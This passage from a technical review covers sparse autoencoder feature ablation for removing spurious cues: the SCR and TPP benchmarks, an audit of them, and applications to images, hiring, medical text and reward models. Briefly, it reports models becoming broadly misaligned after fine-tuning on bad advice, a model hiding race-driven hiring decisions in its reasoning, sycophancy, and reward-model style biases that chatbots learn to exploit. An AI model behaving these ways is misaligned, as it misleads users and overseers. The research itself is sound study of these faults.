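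Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matching features also have the same effect when ablated. The experiment used two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, in three settings, with five SAEs in each. Li paired each sampled feature with its closest available match in another SAE, ablated the two separately, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$. A pair passed if

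$$\frac{\sum \lVert \delta_2 - \delta_1 \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta_1 \rVert^2} \le 0.25$$

where the sums run over a set of test images. A second change in the same direction but half the size would just pass. Depending on the setting, 12% to 70% of the pairs did. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used an SAE whose directions had stayed random, so the passes were not accidental.

A low pass rate for single features matters less for SHIFT because it ablates dozens of features at once, and two such sets could cover nearly the same part of the activation. One SAE may split a feature that another keeps whole. No single match can then reproduce the ablation, but several features together might. Li cites earlier work in which whole subspaces recurred across seeds even where individual features didn't. The SAEs in this experiment were also small and trained on only 4,000 images, so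 SAEs for language models may behave differently.

A researcher could use a second dictionary to check for leakage. They could run SHIFT with one set of SAEs, train a new gender probe on the ablated activations, and look for gender features in a second set of SAEs trained on those same activations. Any clear gender feature in the second set would be one that the first set had missed, and the researcher could ablate it as well.

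## What do automated benchmark scores for cue removal measure?

One dictionary may remove a cue more cleanly than another, and people who design SAEs would like to measure the difference. Because nobody knows a language model's true features, researchers had mostly compared SAEs on sparsity and reconstruction, which don't always correlate with usefulness. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues adapted SHIFT into a score called Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR). SHIFT uses a given dictionary to repair a classifier, and SCR runs the same small repair with many dictionaries to rank them.

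### From SHIFT to SCR

The benchmark trains a linear probe on an ambiguous set, ablates $N$ features of one SAE, and tests the probe on a balanced set. The score is

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased probe's accuracy before the ablation, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended property. A score of 0 means no improvement, 1 means full recovery, and a negative score means the ablation lowered the probe's accuracy.

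The score can depend heavily on whether the benchmark retrains the probe after ablation. In the original SHIFT results on Pythia, ablation raised profession accuracy from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the oracle reached 93.0%. Ablation therefore closed 26.6 points of a 31.1-point gap, so the score would be 0.86. On Gemma, ablation raised accuracy from 67.7% to 76.0%, and the oracle reached 95.0%, so the score would be only 0.30. Retraining then raised the Gemma classifier's accuracy to 95.0%, which would give a score of 1.

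SCR, as originally defined, does not retrain the classifier. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues define the modified classifier as the biased probe with the chosen features set to zero, and Chanin also describes SCR as working without retraining. Some later papers describe it differently. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) include a retraining step in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, and *Aligned Training* (2026) has the classifier learn from SAE features instead of the model's activations. Both took the benchmark from *SAEBench*, so they probably ran the same test and described it loosely.

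SCR is also simpler than SHIFT because it uses a single SAE, at the same layer as the probe. Like SHIFT, it keeps the SAE error in the activation. Once the activations are stored, the calculation doesn't require running the language model again, so it takes about six minutes per SAE.

*SAEBench* averages the score over eight tasks. Four use pairs of professions from Bias in Bios: professor and nurse, architect and journalist, surgeon and psychologist, and attorney and teacher. The other four use pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, such as books and CDs. In the Amazon tasks, the cue is whether the review is favourable, so every book review in the ambiguous set might be positive and every CD review negative.

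If a probe already ignores the cue, there is no bias to remove. In the 2024 work, Karvonen and colleagues therefore kept only pairs on which the biased probe was at least 60% accurate for both the cue and the intended property. Training settings also affected how much the probe relied on the cue. With large training batches on Gemma-2-2B, the probe was less than 55% accurate on gender, while smaller batches produced a more even mixture of gender and profession. The bias removed in SCR thus depends partly on how the experimenters train the probe.

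### Choosing which features to ablate

When the probe reads the same layer as the SAE, estimating a feature's effect takes one multiplication:

$$I_i = (v_i \cdot w)\,(\bar{f}_i^{\,+} - \bar{f}_i^{\,-})$$

The first factor is how strongly the feature's direction pushes the probe's score. The second is the feature's average activation on one class minus its average on the other. A feature that is equally active on both classes gets a score of zero, even if the probe is very sensitive to it. The benchmark ablates the $N$ features with the largest absolute scores.

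The 2024 paper has two versions of this step. In the one closest to SHIFT, $w$ comes from the biased probe, and a language model judges which of the top features are unrelated to the intended property and should be ablated. The other version trains a separate probe to predict gender and uses its weights as $w$, without a language model judge. *SAEBench* adopted this second version, partly to avoid the judge's cost and possible biases.

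That version now needs gender labels, which have to come from biographies in which gender and profession vary separately, since a gender probe trained on the ambiguous set would be the same as the biased probe. The feature skyline in the original SHIFT experiment uses the same idea. A high SCR score can show that an SAE has gender features that a labelled search will find, but not that a person without labels would recognise them.

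There is no principled way to choose $N$. Karvonen and colleagues increased it until the SAEs differed clearly, and used 50 for their main Gemma results. *SAEBench* tries values from 5 to 500 and highlights 20, which is few enough for a person to inspect by hand. Chanin treats 10 as the standard setting. Chanin's averages for two public Gemma-2-2B SAEs show that the choice has a large effect.

| Features ablated | SCR, about 16,000 features | SCR, about 65,000 features |
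|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 0.287 | 0.174 |
| 50 | 0.410 | 0.349 |
| 100 | 0.347 | 0.364 |
| 500 | 0.302 | 0.351 |

Ablating 50 features instead of 10 doubles the larger dictionary's score, a bigger change than the gap between the two dictionaries at either setting. The smaller dictionary scores clearly higher when few features are ablated, which feature splitting in the larger one could explain. From 100 features on, the larger dictionary scores higher, but the gaps are small enough to be noise.

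### Targeted Probe Perturbation

SCR requires two labels for every text, but Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) works with any dataset that sorts texts into several classes. For Bias in Bios, *SAEBench* uses biographies of accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers, and trains one probe to recognise each profession. It then ablates the top $N$ features for one profession and measures how much accuracy each probe loses.

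If $A_j$ is the accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ is its accuracy after ablating the features chosen for class $i$, the score is

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\,(A_i - A_{i,i}) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

Suppose that ablating the dentist features lowers the dentist probe from 95% to 75% and the other probes by two points on average. Dentists then contribute 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18. (The formula in *SAEBench* has the opposite sign, which would give good SAEs negative scores, but published scores are positive.)

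TPP tests whether an SAE keeps related concepts separate. The score is high when ablating features damages the probe for one concept but not the probes for the others. SHIFT needs this separation, but TPP involves no unintended cue or biased classifier, so a good score is only indirect evidence that SHIFT would repair a biased classifier.

### What the scores seemed to show

In 2024, the newer TopK and JumpReLU SAEs scored higher than standard SAEs on both measures. JumpReLU SAEs set a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. SCR was highest for SAEs with about 20 to 100 active features per token. One TopK SAE also reached an encouraging 90% profession accuracy on Pythia.

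*SAEBench* extended the comparison to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Matryoshka SAEs did best on SCR at the usual levels of sparsity. They contain nested dictionaries, and training makes the smaller ones reconstruct the activation on their own, which discourages feature splitting. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, SCR scores got worse for most other designs but generally improved for Matryoshka SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues report that such hierarchical designs lead by 30% to 40% on SCR and on a test for absorption. The lead on SCR appeared in Gemma-2-2B but not in Pythia-160M.

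In an appendix, Karvonen and colleagues reported the odd result that SAEs trained on a version of Pythia-1B with random weights got higher TPP scores than SAEs trained on the real model. They cautioned against reading much into this, because the probes on the random model were less accurate to begin with and TPP was designed to compare SAEs trained on the same model.

Papers proposing new SAEs have used SCR scores as evidence for their designs. *AdaptiveK* (2025) cites "dramatically higher" scores when 10 or 20 features are ablated as a sign that its SAE better separates concepts such as gender and profession. *Aligned Training* reports that its method scores higher than standard training on Pythia-160M, and also on Gemma-2-2B when more than about 110 features are active per token.

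### Chanin's audit

In May 2026, Chanin, an author of *SAEBench*, published an audit of six of its scores and concluded that researchers should not use SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs.

The audit began with noise. Chanin ran each benchmark five times on the larger of the two Gemma SAEs in the table above, changing only the random seed. SCR at $N = 10$ averaged 0.174 with a standard deviation of $s = 0.008$. For two SAEs tested once each, the smallest difference that is reliable at the 95% level is

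$$t_{0.025,\,4} \cdot s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

or 0.031 before rounding $s$. This is about 18% of the average score, so SCR can detect large differences between SAEs but not the small improvements that most new designs offer. TPP is much worse. At $N = 10$ it averaged 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010, so the smallest reliable difference, about 0.04, is larger than the score itself.

Chanin then trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them during training. At $N = 500$, both SCR and TPP fell as training continued, even though reconstruction kept improving. At $N = 10$, TPP rose slightly, but SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

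SCR may well rise quickly at first and then drift down, which would reconcile this result with the 2024 finding that SCR rises with training. The 2024 SAEs trained on only 200 million tokens and reached 85% of their final score in the first 20 million, whereas Chanin's slopes leave out the first 100 million. Because of that omission, Chanin goes too far in reading the decline at $N = 500$ as implying that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. In a separate check at $N = 10$, an SAE with random weights had an SCR of about zero, compared with 0.208 for a trained one.

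The most damaging test used synthetic activations built from 16,384 known features, so Chanin could measure how closely each SAE's directions matched the true ones. The table shows the rank correlation between this measure and the SCR and TPP scores of 35 trained SAEs. A correlation of 1 means the SAEs are in the same order, and −1 means the order is reversed.

| Features ablated | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|
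| 10 | +0.65 | −0.03 |
| 100 | −0.15 | +0.46 |
| 500 | −0.64 | +0.60 |

At $N = 500$, SCR tended to score worse SAEs higher. At $N = 10$ it did fairly well overall, but it ranked a perfect dictionary, made of the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Its rank correlation at $N = 10$ ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 across three variants of the synthetic data. Chanin considers this range too large to be sampling noise, but each variant had only five trained SAEs, so the correlations are very imprecise.

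Chanin's preferred alternative, sae-probes, measures how well a few SAE features can classify texts across 113 datasets. It is far less noisy, but unlike SCR, it doesn't test whether the features' directions are right. When Chanin shuffled an SAE's directions, leaving each feature firing on the same inputs, the sae-probes score stayed at 0.881 while SCR dropped to about zero. Such an SAE would be useless for SHIFT, because ablating its "she" feature would subtract some unrelated direction.

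### Why a better dictionary can score lower

The missing retraining step is a likely cause of these failures, which the audit documents more than it explains. In the toy classifier used earlier to explain SHIFT, where $g$ stands for gender and $p$ for nursing content, an oracle would reach 100%. We can compare a dictionary that captures gender perfectly with one that captures only half of it.

| Share of $g$ that the ablation removes | Score for "nurse" afterwards | Balanced accuracy | SCR |
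|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3g + p - 2$ | 50% | 0 |
| Half | $1.5g + p - 2$ | 75% | 0.5 |
| All | $p - 2$ | 50% | 0 |

The perfect dictionary scores 0 because the probe's constant is now wrong, so the probe classifies everyone as a professor. The flawed dictionary scores 0.5 because it leaves enough of the gender signal to keep female nurses above the cut-off. If the benchmark retrained the probe, the perfect dictionary would score 1. Something similar may have happened to the perfect dictionary in Chanin's test, though nobody seems to have checked.

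Fixing $N$ in advance causes a different problem. In the synthetic tasks, the cue is one known feature or a combination of two. A perfect dictionary needs only one or two ablations to remove it, so at least eight of the ablated features are unnecessary at $N = 10$, and nearly all are at $N = 500$. Some of these extra features may carry the intended property. A poor dictionary spreads the cue over many features, so it benefits more from a large $N$, which could explain why the correlation turns negative. Real gender information is less concentrated, and the scores of the two Gemma SAEs peaked at 50 or 100 ablated features.

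The selection step can also pick the wrong features. *SAEBench* ranks features by their effect on a gender probe but measures the result on the biased profession probe, and the two probes may rely on different features for gender. The score's reliability also depends on the probe's training settings. On the synthetic data, raising the batch size from 16 to 64 lowered the correlation between SCR and true quality from +0.79 to +0.54.

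Retraining the probe after each ablation and choosing $N$ separately for each SAE would address the first two problems. Auditing that version would show whether the idea behind SCR is flawed or only its current form.

### Scores published since the audit

Papers still report both scores. In August 2026, Gupte and colleagues used them at $N = 10$ to study how pruning, which deletes some of a model's weights, affects existing SAEs. They argue that SCR and TPP, together with tests of reconstruction and absorption, cover all the relevant ways an SAE can fail. Deleting the smallest half of the weights lowered SCR from 0.284 to 0.182, averaged over the layers of Gemma-2-2B. This was their largest effect, and it is probably too large for the audit's objection about noise to apply. The difference in TPP between two gentler pruning methods, which scored 0.0330 and 0.0325, is too small to show which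 is better.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) reports TPP at $N = 20$ among other results. In November, *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* relied mainly on probes that read a few SAE features and used both scores as secondary evidence. Its TPP results stayed near zero or changed sign, much as noise would. Neither this paper nor the pruning paper cites the audit, and there seems to be no published reply to Chanin.

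### What the audit means for SHIFT

The audit tests whether SCR ranks SAEs correctly. The main evidence for SHIFT is the measured accuracy of particular classifiers, which doesn't depend on any ranking of SAEs. SHIFT also avoids the score's two likely faults, because it retrains the probe and has no fixed $N$.

The audit weakens the case that newer SAEs would make SHIFT work better. The 90% accuracy from a single TopK SAE still stands because it isn't an SCR score, but it comes from one pair of professions. A higher SCR score is a poor reason to prefer one new design to another. A better way to choose an SAE for SHIFT is to run the whole method, including retraining, with each candidate on a task where a balanced set is available.

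The scores also suggest that professors and nurses on Pythia were an unusually favourable case. That case scored 0.86, while the larger Gemma SAE averaged only 0.36 across the benchmark's tasks at its best setting, even with cue labels to choose the features. Part of the gap may come from misplaced cut-offs that retraining would fix, as it did for the original Gemma classifier, but the published scores can't show how much.

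## Does feature ablation remove unintended cues in other tasks?

Researchers have tried to remove unintended cues from image classifiers, hiring decisions, medical text and the reward models that help train chatbots. Several attempts worked, some better than prompting or retraining. But in nearly every case the researchers already knew the cue and had data that isolated it, so the results are mostly evidence about removing a known cue. Many of the methods also edit neurons or a direction computed from labelled data instead of dictionary features.

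### Hair colour, backgrounds and written words

CLIP is a model trained on images and captions to score how well an image matches a text. It can classify a photograph without further training by comparing it with a short description of each class and choosing the closest. Any cue it relies on therefore comes from its original training, and there is no probe to retrain after an ablation.

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 49,152 features on the layers of CLIP's image network. They tested them on Waterbirds, where the cue is the background, and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The CelebA task was to tell men from women, and the cue was blond hair. If $D_A$ contains the training images with the cue and $D_{\bar A}$ those without it, they ablated the set

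$$F = \left\{\, j \;:\; \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_A}[f_j(x)] > \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\bar A}}[f_j(x)] + \tau \,\right\}$$

They tried thresholds $\tau$ from $10^{-6}$ to 1 at each layer and kept the best one on validation images. A strict search looked for the highest overall and worst-group accuracy. A relaxed search accepted a loss of up to four points in the other groups if the worst group gained. Both searches used cue labels twice, to select the features and to compute worst-group accuracy. The experiment therefore tests whether SAE features separate a known cue from the intended property, without requiring the method to discover the cue. The table gives the worst-group accuracy at the best layer.

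| What they set to zero | CelebA, strict | CelebA, relaxed | Waterbirds, strict | Waterbirds, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.8% | 77.8% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| Random SAE features | 77.8% | 78.9% | 22.4% | 22.6% |
| Neurons chosen by the same rule | 78.9% | 80.6% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| SAE features | 81.1% | 86.7% | 24.6% | 36.6% |

The strict gains are tiny. Every worst-group score for CelebA is a multiple of 1/180, so the group probably has 180 photographs, and the improvement comes from six of them. That improvement is also the best result from nearly 60 combinations of layer and SAE, and choosing the best favours lucky results. The relaxed gain of 16 photographs is harder to explain by luck, because ablating random features never gained more than two.

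On Waterbirds, even the relaxed version classifies only 36.6% of the worst group correctly, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The paper's summary table also makes the strict Waterbirds result look better than it is. It pairs the 24.6% worst-group accuracy with an overall accuracy of 72.0%, but the full results show that these figures come from two different SAEs. The SAE with 24.6% reached 69.0% overall, almost the same as the original model's 68.8%.

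Ablation worked best in early layers for backgrounds (2 and 5) and in later layers for hair (7 to 9). Joseph and colleagues suggest that a diffuse cue such as a background mixes with other information as it passes through the network, while a local detail such as hair stays separate for longer.

Other ways of decomposing CLIP have brought larger gains on Waterbirds. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) rewrites CLIP's output as a sparse combination of named concepts. Removing the background information raised accuracy for water birds on land from 48% to 60%. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) splits the output into 50 concepts and uses text descriptions to find the ones about backgrounds. Removing those improved worst-group accuracy by 22.6%. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) switches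 off whole components of the network. This raised accuracy for water birds on land from 50.7% to 74.6%, but lowered it by 9 to 11 points for each of the two groups whose background matched the bird.

We can't rank the methods by their gains because the starting accuracies in these papers differ too much. The gains do suggest that removing a cue as broad as a background doesn't require tens of thousands of narrow features.

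Ablating SAE features worked better against written words. If somebody writes "tiger" across a photograph of something else, CLIP may classify the photograph as a tiger. Joseph and colleagues added words to copies of ordinary images and selected the features that were more active on the copies. They also included features with similar directions, and ablated 495 features in total. The table gives accuracy on three datasets of images attacked this way. Defense-Prefix, an earlier method, trains a token to place before the class name.

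| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| SAE ablation | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

The ablation lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 0.7 points. It roughly matched the trained defence on two collections and did slightly worse on the third, where combining the two methods worked best. This cue is unusually convenient because a program can produce any number of labelled examples by adding words to images.

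### A language model looks for shortcuts in X-rays

A chest X-ray experiment from Goodfire is closer to SHIFT because a language model judged the features without seeing cue labels. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to detect a collapsed lung. The cue was a chest drain (a tube), as in the X-ray experiment of He and colleagues. The training set was truly ambiguous because it had 576 X-rays with both the condition and a drain, and 576 with neither.

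The probe's input was the output of RAD-DINO, an image model for X-rays, whose weights stayed fixed. Fel and colleagues trained an SAE with 12,288 features on that output and kept the 120 features that best separated the two classes. Claude Opus 5.5 then described what each feature highlighted and scored it from 0 to 10 under two prompts. The first was about whether the feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. The second was more general, about whether the feature marked a spurious cue instead of evidence of the disease. A cut-off of 8 selected 24 features under the first prompt and 38 under the second.

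Fel and colleagues did not ablate these features. They used them to rank X-rays by how strongly the suspected cue was present, and took the difference between the average activations of high-ranked and low-ranked images with the same diagnosis. This gave a direction $v$ for the cue. They then added a penalty to the training loss of the probe. In its simplest form, with $s$ as the probe's score, the loss is

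$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla s \cdot v)^2\big]$$

The slope of a linear probe is its weight vector $w$, so the penalty is $\lambda (w \cdot v)^2$. As $\lambda$ grows, $w \cdot v$ goto zero, and the probe approaches the one we would get by removing $v$ from the activations and training on the rest. A strong penalty on a linear probe therefore amounts to ablation with retraining, but along a direction derived from the features.

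Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data. Several of the penalties based on the language model's choices reached at least 56.0%, usually with up to eight directions instead of one. Directions computed from real drain labels also closed most of the gap between ordinary and balanced training, as did standard erasure methods that used those labels.

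The result depends partly on cue labels. The 600 X-rays used to compute $v$ included equal numbers with and without a drain for each diagnosis, and selecting them this way requires drain labels. Fel and colleagues also chose the strength of the penalty and the number of directions using worst-group accuracy on labelled validation images. Neither step is possible when the cue is unknown. The test set had only 25 patients in each group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points, and a small lead over balanced training is weak evidence of a real difference.

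Still, the judging step worked without drain labels on a task where the cue and the disease always occurred together. Most published versions of SHIFT relied on people who knew the cue was gender. Here, the general prompt mentioned medical equipment but did not name the drain as the shortcut.

### Removing a direction during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the weights of the language model itself, which makes it possible to ablate a cue while the model is learning. Casademunt and colleagues proposed this in 2025 under the name concept ablation fine-tuning. The toy classifier from earlier sections illustrates the difference from ablating afterwards. Let its score for "nurse" be

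$$s = a\,g + b\,p + c$$

where $g$ stands for gender, $p$ for nursing content, and all three weights start at zero. Ordinary training on the ambiguous set might give $a = 3$, $b = 1$ and $c = -2$. Setting $g$ to zero after that leaves a constant that no longer fits. If $g$ is already zero during training, each update to $a$ is zero too, because the update is proportional to $g$. Training has to use $p$ to fit the labels, and $c$ adjusts to suit. Afterwards somebody can switch the ablation off without changing any answer, because $a$ is still zero.

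This argument applies only loosely to a language model, because the model does not start from zero. It may already use gender in ways that fine-tuning does not change, and those uses would return once the ablation ends.

*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) tested a closely related method on emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving bad financial advice, to behave badly on unrelated subjects. As with the ambiguous set, the training examples fit both an intended rule, "give bad advice about money", and an unintended one, "be harmful in general". Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers on other subjects from 0% to 40%.

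An automatic procedure chose the features in three steps:

1. Compare the original model with a misaligned one on 44 prompts, and list the SAE features whose average activation changed most.
2. Test each candidate by steering, which means adding or subtracting its direction while the model runs. A candidate passes if adding it makes the original model misaligned and subtracting it repairs the misaligned one.
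3. Rank the survivors by the size of their effect at a fixed limit on incoherent output, and keep 20.

Nobody judged relevance by reading descriptions, but the procedure needed a model that already showed the unwanted behaviour and judges to recognise it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu then fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty. For features that had risen in the misaligned model, the penalty was

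$$\sum_k \max\!\big(0,\; f_k^{\text{new}} - f_k^{\text{original}}\big)^2$$

and features that had fallen had a mirror-image term. The model could therefore keep using these features as much as before but paid for using them more.

| Strength of the penalty | Misaligned answers | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | – |
| 1,000 | 21% | Negligible incoherence |
| 100,000 | 2.8% | 12% incoherent answers |

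Training only the layers up to the one with the penalty worked better. Misalignment fell from 38% to 3%, and incoherence stayed near its original level. The features found with financial advice also worked for other subjects. Averaged over six domains, one setting cut misalignment by 93%, raised incoherence by 2.7 points and reduced performance on the intended task by 4%. At similar task performance, Ustaomeroglu and Qu got smaller reductions in misalignment from special training prompts, steering during or after training, and keeping the model's outputs close to the original. Random features had little or no effect, and features that passed only the first step worked less well than those that passed all three.

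When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment came back even under strong penalties. They searched again and found other features at the same layer that could produce it, and penalising both sets kept the misalignment rate lower. Copying the original model's activations into that layer also removed the behaviour, so the signal was already in that layer, in directions that the first 20 features did not cover.

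Fel and colleagues saw the same thing in a simpler setting. They trained all of DINOv2, an image model, on a version of Waterbirds in which bird and background always matched. They computed the background's direction from 64 birds pasted onto both backgrounds, so the experiment used cue labels and no SAE. When they penalised a fixed direction, the network gradually moved the background information to another direction. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%.

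Both results confirm that further training can rebuild a removed cue, a risk that SHIFT avoids by leaving the language model's weights fixed.

### Race and gender in hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied language models that decide whether to interview a job applicant. The two had led the work on SCR and SHIFT respectively, but they did not use SAE features here. They took texts that differed in the race or gender of the person described, from a synthetic dataset, and computed the difference between the average activations of the two groups. After rescaling, this gave a direction $u$ of length 1 for each attribute. At every token and every layer, the model then ran with

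$$x' = x - (u \cdot x - b)\,u$$

where $b$ is halfway between the two groups along $u$. This is the same idea as mean-ablation, with a labelled direction in place of a feature. Setting the value to zero instead of $b$ worked for two of the models in early trials but left Gemma-3 unable to produce valid answers.

The bias appeared only under realistic conditions. With short prompts and an instruction not to discriminate, the models treated applicants almost equally. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 points despite the same instruction not to discriminate, always in favour of Black and female applicants. Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to 11. The models' written reasoning did not help detect the bias. For 63 résumés, Claude 4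 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

Editing the activations reduced the gap to less than 2.5 points in every case, and usually to less than 1. Karvonen and Marks could edit activations only in the four open models. The loss in general ability, measured on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, varied between these models.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
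|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

One variant tested a cue that a short word list would miss. Karvonen and Marks removed names from the résumés and added membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or a mostly white university, such as Emory. The models favoured applicants from the Black colleges, and the same edit removed most of this bias, even though its directions came from other texts that signalled race more obviously. A college also signals things besides race, such as region, but an edit aimed at race probably would not remove a preference for a particular region.

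This is encouraging for the untested idea of fitting an eraser on other text before classifying professors and nurses. However, the hiring experiment left out the hardest part of that task. Nobody retrained the models on decisions in which race predicted the outcome, so no training rewarded them for using whatever traces of race remained.

### Stereotypes in generated text

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) ablated a dictionary feature. To find it, they ran hospital discharge summaries through two Gemma-2 models and fitted a sparse linear probe to predict from the SAE features whether a patient was Black or white. In each model, the feature with the largest weight responded to phrases such as "African American". They therefore relied on race labels to choose the feature, although only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race.

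In the smaller model, the passages that activated this feature also included mentions of cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds, which the labels had not specified. To check whether this association affected the output, Ahsan and Wallace increased the feature's activation and asked the models whether a patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 points in the 2B model and 80 points in the 9B model. Increasing a feature for white patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points, respectively.

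They then asked the models to write 500 short case histories for each of three conditions that strongly activated the feature. The table gives the share in which the patient was Black.

| Condition | Model | No change | Prompt against stereotypes | Feature ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | Gemma-2-2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | Gemma-2-2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

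Ablation beat the prompt each time, but a large majority of the fibroid patients were still Black. The ideal share is above zero, since fibroids and gestational hypertension are more common among Black patients. On more realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk from clinical notes, Ahsan and Wallace found that ablation did not reliably reduce bias. They describe their results as mixed and leave open whether SAEs are more useful there than careful prompting.

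Their study also showed that sorting features by their descriptions can lead to mistakes. Neuronpedia described one feature as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital notes it fired on heart valve replacements. A person applying SHIFT to a medical classifier could easily judge this feature irrelevant and ablate it. Ahsan and Wallace had a language model write new descriptions from clinical text, which is a sensible precaution in any specialised field.

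Looking for individual neurons whose activations change when a prompt mentions a different group takes less compute than using an SAE. In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except for one attribute, such as whether a job applicant was Christian or Muslim. They scored each neuron by the absolute difference in its average activation between the two prompts and set the highest-scoring neurons to zero. Zeroing at most 40 neurons in Llama-3.2-1B preserved 99.5% of its performance on tests of reasoning and general knowledge, but bias sometimes fell and sometimes grew.

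Martra and colleagues trace this to the absolute value in their score, which discards the direction of a neuron's effect. Suppose that one neuron pushes an answer 3 units towards a stereotype and another pushes it 2 units away, leaving a bias of 1. Removing only the first changes the bias to −2, removing only the second raises it to 3, and removing both brings it to zero. SHIFT also selects features for a circuit by the absolute size of their effect, but a person then tries to ablate every feature related to the cue, whichever way it pushes. Retraining can then correct much of any remaining imbalance.

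### Formatting, length and flattery in reward models

A reward model scores a chatbot's responses, and developers train the chatbot to score well. If the reward model gives higher scores to long or neatly formatted responses, the chatbot learns to produce those. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ablated SAE features to remove a preference for Markdown, the markup for headings, bullet points and bold text.

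They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 responses with Markdown and remove the markup from a copy of each. Comparing the two versions isolates the cue, so it serves the same purpose as cue labels. They computed how much more active each feature was on the Markdown version, ranked the features by how large and consistent this difference was, and set the top ten to zero. Across six reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on the Hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse response tends to have the more attractive style, with little or no loss of overall accuracy.

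Most of the candidate features were in layers 1 to 3, near the input, where one would expect simple detectors of asterisks and number signs. This raises the same doubt as the pronoun features in the profession classifier. Stripping the markup from every response before scoring it removes the cue completely and needs no SAE, so ablation has to outperform this baseline.

Another difference from SHIFT is that, after zeroing the features, Sun and colleagues replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which discards the SAE error. In the layers they used, reconstruction without any ablation already shifted the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 on average, so part of the change in the scores may come from the reconstruction rather than the ten features. Beyond layer 9 the reconstructions became much worse, because the SAEs came from the base model and the reward models had diverged from it. The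 method would therefore be unable to remove a cue that appears only in later layers.

Length is harder to handle because a response may be long for good reasons. *One Bias After Another* (2026) notes that spurious correlation alone doesn't explain the preference for length well, and that attempts to remove this preference often overcorrect. It uses probes for a narrower aim, which is to stop extra words from making a wrong answer beat a right one. Maths questions suit this aim because correct answers to them can be short or long.

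Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, took on length, confidence and flattery together. They trained an SAE-like network on the differences between preferred and rejected responses, but reserved one dimension for each attribute and used measured differences and deliberate rewrites to give it the intended meaning. They then found the direction $C$ in the reward model's final activation $h$ that varies with an attribute, and changed the final weights $w$ to

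$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the new score $w' \cdot h$ equals the old weights applied to $h$ with its component along $C$ removed. The edit is therefore closer to erasing a labelled concept than to ablating an interpreted feature. Averaged over five reward models, accuracy on RM-Bench Hard rose from 52.5% to 60.8%, compared with 56.7% for the better of two retraining methods. Accuracy rose by 18 points on pairs of responses in which style conflicts with people's preferences. The method selects edits for a new dataset without preference labels, but only for attributes on its fixed list.

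Fel and colleagues studied sycophancy in OLMo 3, an open language model. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses had made the model more likely to abandon an answer when a user objected. Yet a language model judged fewer than 1% of the responses in those pairs to be sycophantic, and more of these were rejected responses than preferred ones. Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs barely reduced the sycophancy.

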